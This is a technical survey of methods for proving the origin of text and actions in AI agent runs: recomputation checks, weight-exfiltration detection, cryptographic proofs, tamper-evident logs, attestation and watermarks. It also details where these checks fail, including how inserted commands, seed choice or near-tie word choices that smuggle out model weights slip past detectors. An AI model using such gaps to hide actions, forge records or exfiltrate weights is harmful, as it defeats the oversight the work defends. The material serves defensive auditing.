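Checking a reply with a prefill takes about as much arithmetic as generating it, but the hardware works on many positions at once instead of reloading data for each new token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, estimate that a prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation. A verifier can save far more compute by checking only a random sample of replies. In an agent run, one pass over the final prompt can also cover many turns if the harness only appended to the conversation.

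### Why an exact comparison fails

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Two runs with the same model, prompt and seed should give the same text, but rounding often makes them differ. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice. Each addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

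Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling, and this can change the results. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server's scheduler and cache can change results too, so repeatable output requires control over the whole system.

These differences are tiny and change which token is chosen only when two candidates have almost the same score. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changed tokens are rare and tend to occur at such near-ties. But after one changed token, the two runs continue from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different outputs.

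Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and merged the replies into a tree. At about 95% of the points in the tree, every reply that reached that point continued with the same token, compared with 99.8% for a Llama model on the team's own system. A verifier can therefore reproduce most tokens if it always uses the recorded text as context rather than its own earlier choices. A near-tie between two candidate tokens then causes one mismatch without affecting later comparisons.

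### How Token-DiFR scores a token

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences but penalises large departures. It relies on the way many servers sample. Instead of drawing a token from the probabilities, the software adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total, which has the same effect:

z(v) = ℓ(v) + T × g(v)

Here ℓ(v) is the model's score for token v, T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is, and g(v) is the random number. The seed determines every g(v), so a verifier who has the seed can regenerate them all. If t is the recorded token and t̂ is the token with the verifier's highest total, the score for that position is the margin

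δ = z(t̂) − z(t)

The margin is zero when the two tokens are the same and small when they nearly tie. Many servers rule out unlikely tokens before sampling. If the record contains a token that the verifier would have ruled out, the margin is infinite, so the method caps every margin. The verifier averages the capped margins over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

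### An invented example

Suppose a model's reply is "The test fails because the server uses local time. I will check the date format first." A relay adds "The user has approved deleting the build folder." The numbers below are made up, each word or full stop counts as one token, and the temperature is 1. After "I will", the verifier calculates these totals:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total | Margin if recorded |
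|---|---|---|---|---|
| "check" | 4.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 0 |
| "convert" | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| "delete" | 3.1 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The model gives "convert" the highest score, so a test based on probability alone would find nothing odd about it. With this seed, however, the model would have written "check", which is what the record contains. The whole reply gives these results:

| Sentence | Tokens | Matches | Sum of margins | Average margin |
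|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The test fails because the server uses local time." | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "I will check the date format first." | 8 | 7 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| "The user has approved deleting the build folder." | 9 | 4 | 11.7 | 1.3 |

The mismatch starts at the first word of the added sentence, because the trusted copy would have ended the reply there. Some later tokens still match. For example, "folder" is likely after "deleting the build" no matter who wrote the sentence.

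If the relay had put the sentence in the middle, the genuine text after it would probably have looked foreign too. Each token's random number depends on its position in the reply, and the insertion would have moved every later token. The start of a suspicious stretch is therefore better evidence than its end.

In the earlier example of the deleted build folder, the relay's command should fail the check and the model's apology should pass. The altered transcripts from the July incident should pass too, because recomputation tests who wrote a command, not whether the harness ran it.

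### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues had three open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, write replies of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts. Some runs had no deliberate fault but used different graphics processors, split the model over four processors, or used different serving software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed, a slightly higher temperature, or weights compressed to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its output.

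The team measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect detection. A stricter version counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. The table gives both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: strict AUC | Wrong seed: AUC | Wrong seed: strict AUC |
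|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.547 | 0.871 | 0.674 |
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 | 0.983 | 0.867 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The team's main result is that the method detects 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. This is the ordinary AUC, so an auditor who could tolerate few false accusations would want more tokens. Smaller faults were much harder to detect. With the temperature at 1.1 instead of 1.0, the AUC for this model was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens.

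The wrong-seed runs are the study's closest thing to inserted text. The same model wrote the text but used different random numbers from those in the record. Exact matches fell to between 76% and 85%, compared with 95% or more in honest runs. Text from a person or a different model should usually be easier to detect, because the trusted copy will assign low probability to more of it, but the study didn't test this.

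Short insertions are harder to detect than the table suggests. The team drew each batch's tokens at random from many replies, but an inserted sentence is continuous text, in which one surprising word can make the next few predictable. Averaging over a long reply can also hide the insertion. If the reply in the invented example had been 1,000 tokens long, the added sentence would have raised the average margin to only about 0.012, which is below the 0.02 average for honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on an older type of processor.

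A verifier looking for inserted text should therefore examine short stretches or the largest margins. Karvonen and colleagues tried a version of the test that uses only the most extreme margins. It detected a simulated fault affecting 1% of tokens, which the plain average had missed, but it needed 10,000 tokens. A single large margin is weak evidence, because about one in 1,000 genuine tokens in the runs on the older processor had a margin above 4, so this test could miss a relay that changed one word of a command.

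### What the seed adds

Without the seed, a verifier can still calculate how likely the model was to write each token. According to Karvonen and colleagues, detecting compression and similar faults this way takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as it would with the seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature.

Checking without the seed is also a weaker test of origin, because it can show only that the model could plausibly have written a reply, not that it did so in this run. For all three models, text written with the wrong seed was, on average, almost exactly as likely as honest text.

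An operator who can choose the seed could try many until the model produces a particular short answer, which would then pass the test. To prevent this, someone else has to supply the seed, or it has to be fixed before the run. No seed is needed when the server always takes the highest-scoring token, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could then behave honestly only on requests that use this setting.

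### Activation fingerprints

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its scores. They contain more information than the tokens, because they can differ even when the tokens match. In Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies the activations a by a random matrix P and saves the much shorter result, f = Pa. The verifier computes its own version, f̂, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. They must use the same matrix, but they don't need the same sampling seed.

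This method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. It needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method. But the provider has to change its software to save the fingerprints, so the method doesn't work on transcripts recorded before that change.

Karvonen and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues warn that activation fingerprints don't show that a model sampled the text. A dishonest provider could write anything, run the correct model over it and save valid fingerprints. The fingerprints would show only that the text and the activations are consistent with the model. The experiments support the warning, since the strict AUC for a wrong seed with 16 tokens was 0.506, almost exactly chance.

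Fingerprints are therefore useful for catching a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, because producing them requires running the expensive one. They are poor evidence about who wrote a command, because the model also produces genuine activations when it reads text it didn't write, such as a prefill or a relay's command that the harness sends back as history.

### Detecting stolen weights

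Rinberg and colleagues use recomputation against a different threat, an attacker who controls the server running a model and smuggles out its weights by hiding them in ordinary replies, for example through small word choices. A separate verification server rechecks a random sample of replies and flags tokens that would be unlikely under honest sampling.

The protection depends on several assumptions:

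- The verification server is honest.
- A secure, append-only log holds every input, output and seed.
- The attacker can't predict which replies the server will check.
- The attacker can't influence the seeds.
- No information leaves by another route, such as the timing of replies.

The team tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. About 0.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest tokens received the worst possible score, so the team also checked whether each token was among the model's top few candidates. For that model, an attacker avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry hidden information. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

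The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but the main text gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the higher rate and about 100 at the lower. Investigating every flag would be impractical at the higher rate, although a verifier could still look for users or machines with unusually many flagged tokens.

The remaining 0.5% exists because an attacker can choose freely between tokens that nearly tied. Someone forging a transcript has the same freedom but would find it much less useful. Near-ties are often between similar words, and a forger who needs a particular false command can't rely on a near-tie occurring in the right place.

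### What the record has to contain

A failed check shows that the recorded reply doesn't fit the recorded prompt and settings. The reply may contain inserted text, or the record may be incomplete. If a relay added a hidden instruction, or the server cleared an old tool result, text that the model did write could fail a check based on the saved transcript. Claude Code's session files would often cause this problem because they don't contain the complete request.

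Karvonen and colleagues saw the effect when they checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to the reference, and SiliconFlow's was consistent with the compressed version the company advertises. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

To make a later check possible, someone has to keep:

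- the complete prompt as the model received it, including any hidden system prompt
- the exact tokens of the prompt and the reply, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways
- the seed and the method for turning it into random numbers
- the temperature, the rules for excluding unlikely tokens, and any grammar that restricted the output
- the exact versions of the model and the serving software

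Some servers speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens that the large model accepts or replaces. The record must also show how the server chose each token in this case. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this technique or output restricted by a grammar. The lack of a grammar test matters for agents because their tool calls often have to follow a fixed format, and a verifier who recomputed the output without the grammar could flag genuine calls.

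Better serving software could make parts of this test easier. *LLM-42* (2026) replays tokens in a fixed arrangement so that repeated runs give the same result, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system whose output on a given type of processor doesn't depend on the server's other requests. If providers adopted such methods, a verifier with the same hardware and software could require an exact match, so that text with even one changed word would fail the test.

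### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that a model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. For each reply, it produces a proof that the committed weights give this output from this prompt and seed. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the hardware. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else, not even the weights.

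Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues called the computation they require prohibitive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the earlier system zkLLM. Proving times still vary widely. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, took about 525 seconds on an ordinary processor with only 16 tokens of context.

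*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a large improvement. On one graphics processor, Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It covers every generated token and the stopping rule, so a provider can't secretly cut an answer short.

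Sable proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. This version's top choice matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version from the start, and could not usually prove a reply that an ordinary server had already generated. Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct all the weights, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

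FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and processes about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor, or about nine seconds for each 1,024-token window. By default, each proof checks only the token right after the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a shortened reply passes as a complete one.

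*FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to full replies, including reasoning that the customer can't see, but its demonstration appears to use a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. No published system yet checks every sampled token from a large model while keeping the weights hidden.

Proving time is a bigger problem for agents because their prompts are long. Sable's longest test was 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds, and a coding agent may send a longer prompt than that hundreds of times in one run. For now, a provider could feasibly prove a few disputed replies but not everything an agent writes.

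### Who can run the check when the weights are secret

Anyone who has the records and enough computing power can recompute an open model's reply, but only the provider and the people it gives access to can do this for a closed model. Other outsiders can only compare a service's answers statistically, which can't establish who wrote a particular passage.

A provider can find faults and intruders on its servers by checking its own replies, but the result is less convincing when the provider is a suspect in a dispute. An outside auditor could run the check on the provider's premises or have the provider run it in a trusted execution environment, but would still need evidence that the weights used in the check belong to the model that served the customer.

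The provider also has to keep the old model available to run. Unless OpenAI restores the research model it deactivated after the July incident, nobody can recompute that model's transcripts, even with complete records.

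## Evidence for a whole agent run

Every reply left in a transcript could pass a recomputation check even if someone had removed an important one. Signatures and attestations have the same limit when each covers a single response. A whole run can include hundreds of model calls, tool results and hand-offs to other agents, so an investigator also needs evidence that nothing is missing and that the software carried out the recorded actions.

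Zhou proves that when agents hand work along a chain, one unverifiable agent in the middle makes it impossible to verify any later agent's behavior from end to end. The later agents may have done exactly what the record shows, but they worked from material of unknown origin. In Zhou's design, both sides sign the record of each exchange, so neither can later change its account alone.

### Append-only logs

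An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Ordinary storage can't enforce this against the person who controls it, so most designs make changes detectable instead. The simplest design uses a hash chain and sends its latest value to an outside witness. The witness is an organisation with no stake in the run, and it stores the value and the time it arrived without needing to see the entries.

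Suppose an agent publishes a program although a test has failed. Its harness writes five entries and sends the final chain value to a witness. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256. To keep the arithmetic visible, this invented example gives each entry a small number m and calculates

cᵢ = (3 × cᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ) mod 97, starting from c₀ = 0

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97.

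| Entry | Content | m | Chain value | Chain value if someone later deletes entry 3 | Chain value if entry 3 was false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model asks to run the tests | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | The harness runs them | 45 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | Result: one test failed | 7 | 56 | Deleted | 2 |
| 4 | The model asks to publish the program | 30 | 4 | 79 | 36 |
| 5 | The harness publishes it | 21 | 33 | 64 | 32 |

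The witness holds the value 33. If the operator later deletes entry 3 to hide the failed test, the remaining entries give 64, and a reader who asks the witness will see the mismatch. A forger could easily, with this toy function but not with SHA-256, find a different entry that restores the value 33.

In the last column, the harness wrote "all tests passed" (m = 50) during the run, calculated 32 and sent it to the witness. A reader who recalculates the chain also gets 32, so the log passes. Nobody calculated 33 in this case, so the reader has nothing to compare the false entry with. An entry that the harness never wrote is just as hard to detect, because the chain covers only the entries written to it.

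The witness also protects only the entries that came before the last value it received. If the harness reports only once, at the end of a run, the operator can rewrite any entry until then. More frequent reports leave less time for rewriting.

To check a single entry in a hash chain, a reader needs the hash of every later entry. A Merkle tree needs much less. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. For five entries:

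h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅)

To prove that the log contains the failed test, the log's keeper shows the reader entry 3 and the values h₄, h₁₂ and h₅. The reader computes the root from these and compares it with the witness's copy. The other four entries stay private. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 such values.

*Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log of signed tool requests. It describes a Merkle tree with short proofs, but its formula for adding an entry hashes the old root together with the new entry, which produces a hash chain. Software that followed the formula would need much longer proofs. Each request is signed before the tool runs, so the signature isn't evidence of what the tool did.

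A dishonest keeper could maintain two logs and show them to different readers. Witnesses can catch this by comparing the roots they hold. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, combines Merkle trees with such comparisons, and Zhou cites it as a precedent.

### KNOX

A log is better evidence if readers can verify the program that writes it. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that runs the models, the harness and the recorder in trusted execution environments. The system was built for regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise tests of an AI system before it goes on sale.

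In KNOX, a planner model reads the user's request and writes an ordered list of the tool calls it expects. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task. Before each tool call runs, a program called the reference monitor compares the call's tool, arguments and position with the list and blocks any call that differs. Only the executor reads tool results, so instructions hidden in a web page can't change the list.

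Only the monitor writes the record, which includes blocked calls. The last value of a hash chain covers the content and order of all the entries.

When several agents work in parallel, the record branches. A second value, the structure root, covers the type of each entry and its place in the branches. KNOX produces seven kinds of attestation:

| Attestation | What it binds together | What a verifier may conclude |
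|---|---|---|
| Policy | The user's request, the regulations, the expected tool calls and the permissions | The planner derived the policy from this request, and nobody replaced it |
| Model call | The model's weights, its input and its output | These weights produced this output from this input |
| Monitor's decision | The proposed action, the expected one, the rules and the verdict | The monitor checked the action first, and the tool ran only if every check passed |
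| Legal judgment | The action, the text of the regulation, the judging model and its answer | This judging model gave this answer, which may be wrong |
| Interruption | The state of the run, the cause and the pending action | The run stopped here, and the pending action did not run |
| Hand-off | The subtasks and the expected calls for each | The planner started exactly these subagents |
| Whole record | The last chain value, the structure root and the signing key | The record is what ran in this environment |

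A verifier can check all this offline by recomputing the chain and the structure root, comparing them with the hardware quote, matching the weights to the claimed models, and confirming that every permitted call was on the list. If everything agrees, the record of that run is complete and unaltered. A consistent chain without a valid quote indicates an unfinished run, and a mismatch indicates tampering. Several regulators can each do this without trusting one another.

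The hardware quote took about 4 milliseconds and each signature about 0.1 milliseconds. With every check turned on, the extra work took 0.023% to 0.083% of the computing time for a single agent, and at most 0.42% for several agents in parallel. These figures exclude the single hash of the weights at the start and the overhead of running models in a trusted execution environment, which was below 7% in benchmarks cited by Duddu and colleagues.

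The tests covered 400 cases with 40 sets of tools, such as Gmail and GitHub, but the team replaced the real tools with functions that returned placeholder answers. The monitor blocked every attempted departure from the list, as an exact comparison should. It could not detect what a tool did while running, and on its own it stopped only 74% of unauthorised system calls (requests to the operating system). Filters in the operating system stopped the rest. The judging model was less reliable, blocking every unlawful disclosure by two of the executor models but only 81.8% of those by the third.

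### What KNOX leaves open

KNOX records what each tool returned but doesn't establish whether it was true, so a false result like those in the July incident would be recorded as authentic tool output. Duddu and colleagues discuss that incident and argue that KNOX could block an agent's network access and let a verifier confirm that the operating system had enforced the block. But they also concede that the hardware quote doesn't directly cover the filters for each request, so the quote alone can't show that the filters were installed. They leave fixing this to future work, so their claim about the incident is too strong for the current design.

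The record is also complete only within a single run. If the machine crashes or its operator pauses it, KNOX discards the whole run in memory, including unfinished attestations. An operator could stop an embarrassing run and start another, and a regulator would not learn of the first unless an outside witness had recorded its start.

Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and write that KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers have defended against the recent attacks on memory. This seriously limits the guarantees when a regulator is testing a company that owns its servers.

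The fixed list of tool calls would also work badly for a coding agent, which usually has to read the error message before it can select a file to edit. The monitor would therefore block much of the agent's legitimate work. Duddu and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in a sandbox, where the share of blocked actions is informative. A version that recorded every action without requiring a list would be more practical for everyday use, but it would no longer stop unexpected commands.

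### Action evidence packages

Many organisations would want to keep their existing agent and add hardware evidence to its log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from an "action evidence package", a signed, append-only record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The agent's own software writes the package, so if someone has secretly replaced the model, the package can be well formed and correctly signed but still wrong.

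His design adds a quote from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores hashes of the software a computer loads and signs them on request. One of its registers holds a hash of the model. When the agent records an outcome, the software includes a hash of the outcome and a fresh nonce from the verifier in the data the TPM signs. The quote thus ties that outcome to the machine's state.

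The verifier gives separate verdicts on the action and the machine. It judges the action authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, based on the package and the organisation's policy. It judges the machine "attested" if its state matches the expected one, "contested" if it doesn't, and "expired" if the evidence is too old. The purpose of the design is to catch actions that look authorised but were taken on a contested machine.

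Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model hash in the register | Contested |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a valid quote | Rejected |

The experiment shows that the parts work together, but Sokolov says clearly that it gives no hardware guarantee. The TPM was a software emulator on one workstation. He put a placeholder hash into the register instead of the hash of a real model file, and the evidence package was synthetic. He used a minimal program instead of a full verifier, and it did not check the manufacturer's endorsements.

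Real hardware would remove some of these limits, but if the harness recorded a false outcome, the quote would still bind that outcome to a genuine machine. The hardware helps with this only if the measurement covers both the harness and the model, and a reviewer has checked the harness's code. The nonce also requires a verifier to be available during the run. Sokolov allows timestamps instead, which would suit unattended agents better.

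### A signed account of the route

When a run uses a closed model through a relay, the record also needs evidence of where each request went. AEGIS protects the text on its way through a relay but leaves no receipt. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) adds a receipt. Its relay software also runs in an enclave, which hides the text from the relay's operator.

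With each request, the client sends a contract that lists the providers and models the relay may try first, the alternatives, the failures that justify switching, the maximum number of attempts and the prices. For example, a client could require provider A and allow provider B only after a timeout at A. The enclave blocks any route that the contract or the operator's own policy forbids. At the end, it signs a record that lists every attempt, the token count the provider reported, the expected charge and a hash of the complete response.

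This can expose a hidden switch between providers. In one test, Wang and Tian removed the failed first attempt from a record and kept the successful second one. The client's software rejected the record because the contract didn't allow the relay to start with the second provider.

In a test on one computer, handling one request at a time, the protection added 0.44 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. A prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves completed 30 live requests to a model listed as GPT-5.5. Each request had only one permitted route, so the team tested switching only with simulated providers.

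Wang and Tian don't claim that the set of records is complete. The relay's operator can withhold the signed record, leaving the client with a response it can't confirm, so an agent should wait for the record before doing anything irreversible. The record shows only the model name the relay requested, so it can't establish which model the provider ran. If the record's hashes become public, someone who guesses a prompt can also use them to confirm the guess.

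### Who should hold the recorder

| Keeper | What the keeper can observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | Nearly everything, including inserted text | Its own faults affect the record, and the agent may be able to alter it |
| The provider | Requests and responses at its own servers | It can't see which commands ran, and it may be a party to the dispute |
| The operator of the agent | Commands that reach its machines, if it records them outside the harness | It may want to hide an incident |
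| An outside party | Only what others send | It can't tell whether an entry was true |

Sokolov compares an agent's log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and independent investigators open. The comparison is useful because it separates building a recorder from reading it. It fits agents less well in that a flight recorder takes readings from instruments throughout the aircraft, while an agent's recorder often receives its information from the harness it is supposed to check.

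A better arrangement would use two recorders with different owners. The provider would sign each response, and the operator would log the commands that ran, using a program that neither the harness nor the agent can alter. An outside party would hold the latest hashes of both logs. A command that appears in one log but not the other would reveal a substitution by a relay, a harness or an agent. Inspect already records model calls and executed commands as separate events, but one program writes both.

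This comparison could have exposed the substituted commands in July if the agents had been unable to reach the second recorder. But OpenAI was both provider and operator, so it would have owned both logs. Outsiders would still have had to trust OpenAI unless another organisation had held the hashes from the start.

The outside party could hold the full text instead, so that the operator couldn't destroy it. But agent transcripts can contain source code, personal data and passwords, and a central store of them would attract attackers. Zhou's ledger stores only hashes of the content for this reason. If the operator deletes the text, though, the outside party can prove that an entry existed but not what it contained. For most runs, hashes are probably enough. For runs that could cause serious harm, the operator could also deposit an encrypted copy and give part of the key to someone else, so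 that neither could open or withhold it alone.

Hashing and signing appear to add little overhead, based on the measurements from KNOX and Zhou's figure of less than 0.02%. Storage can be a much larger burden if the recorder saves each request in full. Suppose a run makes 200 requests, each adding 1,000 tokens to the conversation. Because every request repeats what came before, the full requests contain about 20 million tokens in total. Saving each new piece once takes only 200,000. A reader can then rebuild each full request from the pieces and check it against a saved hash, as long as the log also records any edits to the history.

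### What the law requires

The EU AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to keep such records. Its Article 12 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall into neither category.

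The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets start dates of December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

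Once the duty applies, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The provider is the company that puts the AI system on the market, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model. Organisations that use a high-risk system have a similar duty under Article 26.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, except for remote biometric identification. For that use, Article 12 lists the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough because many serious failures arise from unclear delegation or poor human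 oversight.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, and the July amendment did not postpone this article. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

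The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office demand information from the companies it supervises, inspect them, and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that knowingly handed over a falsified log would risk a fine, but someone would first have to discover the falsification, and the amendment prescribes no technical means of doing so.

None of these logging or incident rules requires proof of origin. Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or outside witnesses, and it doesn't require logs to distinguish a model's words from text the harness added. Article 50 comes closest, because it requires providers to give synthetic text a machine-detectable mark showing that it is AI-generated. The mark doesn't have to identify the model or the run, and the harness's notices could carry it too if another model wrote them. Systems that were on the market before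 August 2026 had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

Duddu and colleagues derive their requirement for tamper-resistant evidence from Article 57, under which authorities provide written proof of the activities in a regulatory sandbox. Tamper resistance is a reasonable design goal, but under the article, the authority could base this proof entirely on logs that the company supplied.

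## Finding the author from the text alone when the logs are gone

Sometimes an investigator has no log or signature, only the finished text. Someone may have pasted an agent's answer into an email, or a company may have kept a report and deleted the transcript behind it. A text watermark can help because it is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it stays with the text when someone copies it. Detecting the watermark requires only the text and a secret key, while recomputation requires the model's weights and the full prompt.

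### How a watermark gets into the words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple watermark. Before the model samples each token, software uses a key and the preceding tokens to select a share γ of the vocabulary, called the "green list". The software adds a constant δ to the score of every token on the list and then samples as usual. Because the list depends on the preceding tokens, a word can be on it in one sentence and not in the next.

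To check a text of T tokens, someone with the key recreates the split at each position and counts the preferred tokens, g. Text without the watermark should contain about γT of them. The score

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that number. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this calculation doesn't require access to the model.

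Here are two invented cases with γ = 0.5:

| | Passage | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, T | 200 | 20 |
| Preferred tokens, g | 140 | 14 |
| Preferred tokens expected by chance | 100 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 7.07 | 2.24 |
| z | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Chance that unmarked text scores as high | Less than 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 17 |

Both texts contain 70% preferred tokens, but only the passage is long enough for that percentage to be good evidence of a watermark. In a run with 300 unmarked commands of this length, about 17 would score at least 1.8 by chance, so the command's score can't establish whether it was watermarked.

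The last row comes from counting the possible outcomes exactly. The usual normal approximation would give 1 in 27 for the command, which understates the risk of a false alarm. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that detectors that use z-scores flag more unmarked text than expected.

An investigator could pool ten commands from one run to get 200 tokens, but the result would describe the group and not the disputed command. If nine genuine commands had 14 preferred tokens each and a tenth, inserted by a relay, had 10, the pooled z-score would still be 5.1.

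### Why commands and code are hard to mark

A watermark can only influence the text where the model has a choice between tokens. Suppose δ = 2 and two tokens are equally likely. If one of them is preferred, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if one token has a probability of 99.9% and only the other is preferred, the likely token still comes up 99.3% of the time. Much of a command is like this, because a folder's path or an option's name has to be exactly right. The watermark has no effect where a required format permits only one token.

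Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured the difference with SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a value of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher value wins. The detector averages these values over the text. The average should be about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

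The team tested two open models, with the detector set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. The detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59% at 400. On code, the AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart, and most of the other samples were short.

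A stronger watermark can damage code by pushing the model towards wrong tokens. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) therefore watermarks only the positions where several tokens are plausible. This protects the program but doesn't increase the number of positions that can carry the watermark.

Tool calls are also a problem because, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, most of the sampled tokens are lost when software turns an agent's output into structured records. Some researchers have therefore moved the watermark from the words to the agent's decisions, such as which tool it uses next. A choice between two equally good tools carries at most one bit, so distinguishing 1,000 agents would take at least ten such choices. Agents often have only one suitable tool. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) calls it an open question how reliably such marks can be recovered when an agent's working conditions keep changing.

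### A different key for each agent

A team of agents may produce one document together. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, try to recover which agent wrote each segment of such a document after the names and logs have gone. Their method gives each agent its own key, and an auditor holds a registry of all the keys. It works as follows:

1. The agent's key and the preceding token determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary.
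2. Software puts the model's scores in that order, adds a small wave-shaped pattern, restores the original order and samples a token.
3. The auditor later recreates the shuffle for every registered agent and reads off the height of the wave at each recorded token.
4. The auditor averages these heights over windows of 64 tokens. The average should be above zero for the agent that wrote the text and close to zero for the others.
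5. A lasting change in the leading agent's margin over the runner-up marks a boundary between segments. The auditor credits each segment to the agent with the best score.

The team tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and groups of four, five or six agents. The agents worked in a chain, in a tree or around one central agent, with 484 samples for each combination of group size and layout. The table gives the range over all nine combinations.

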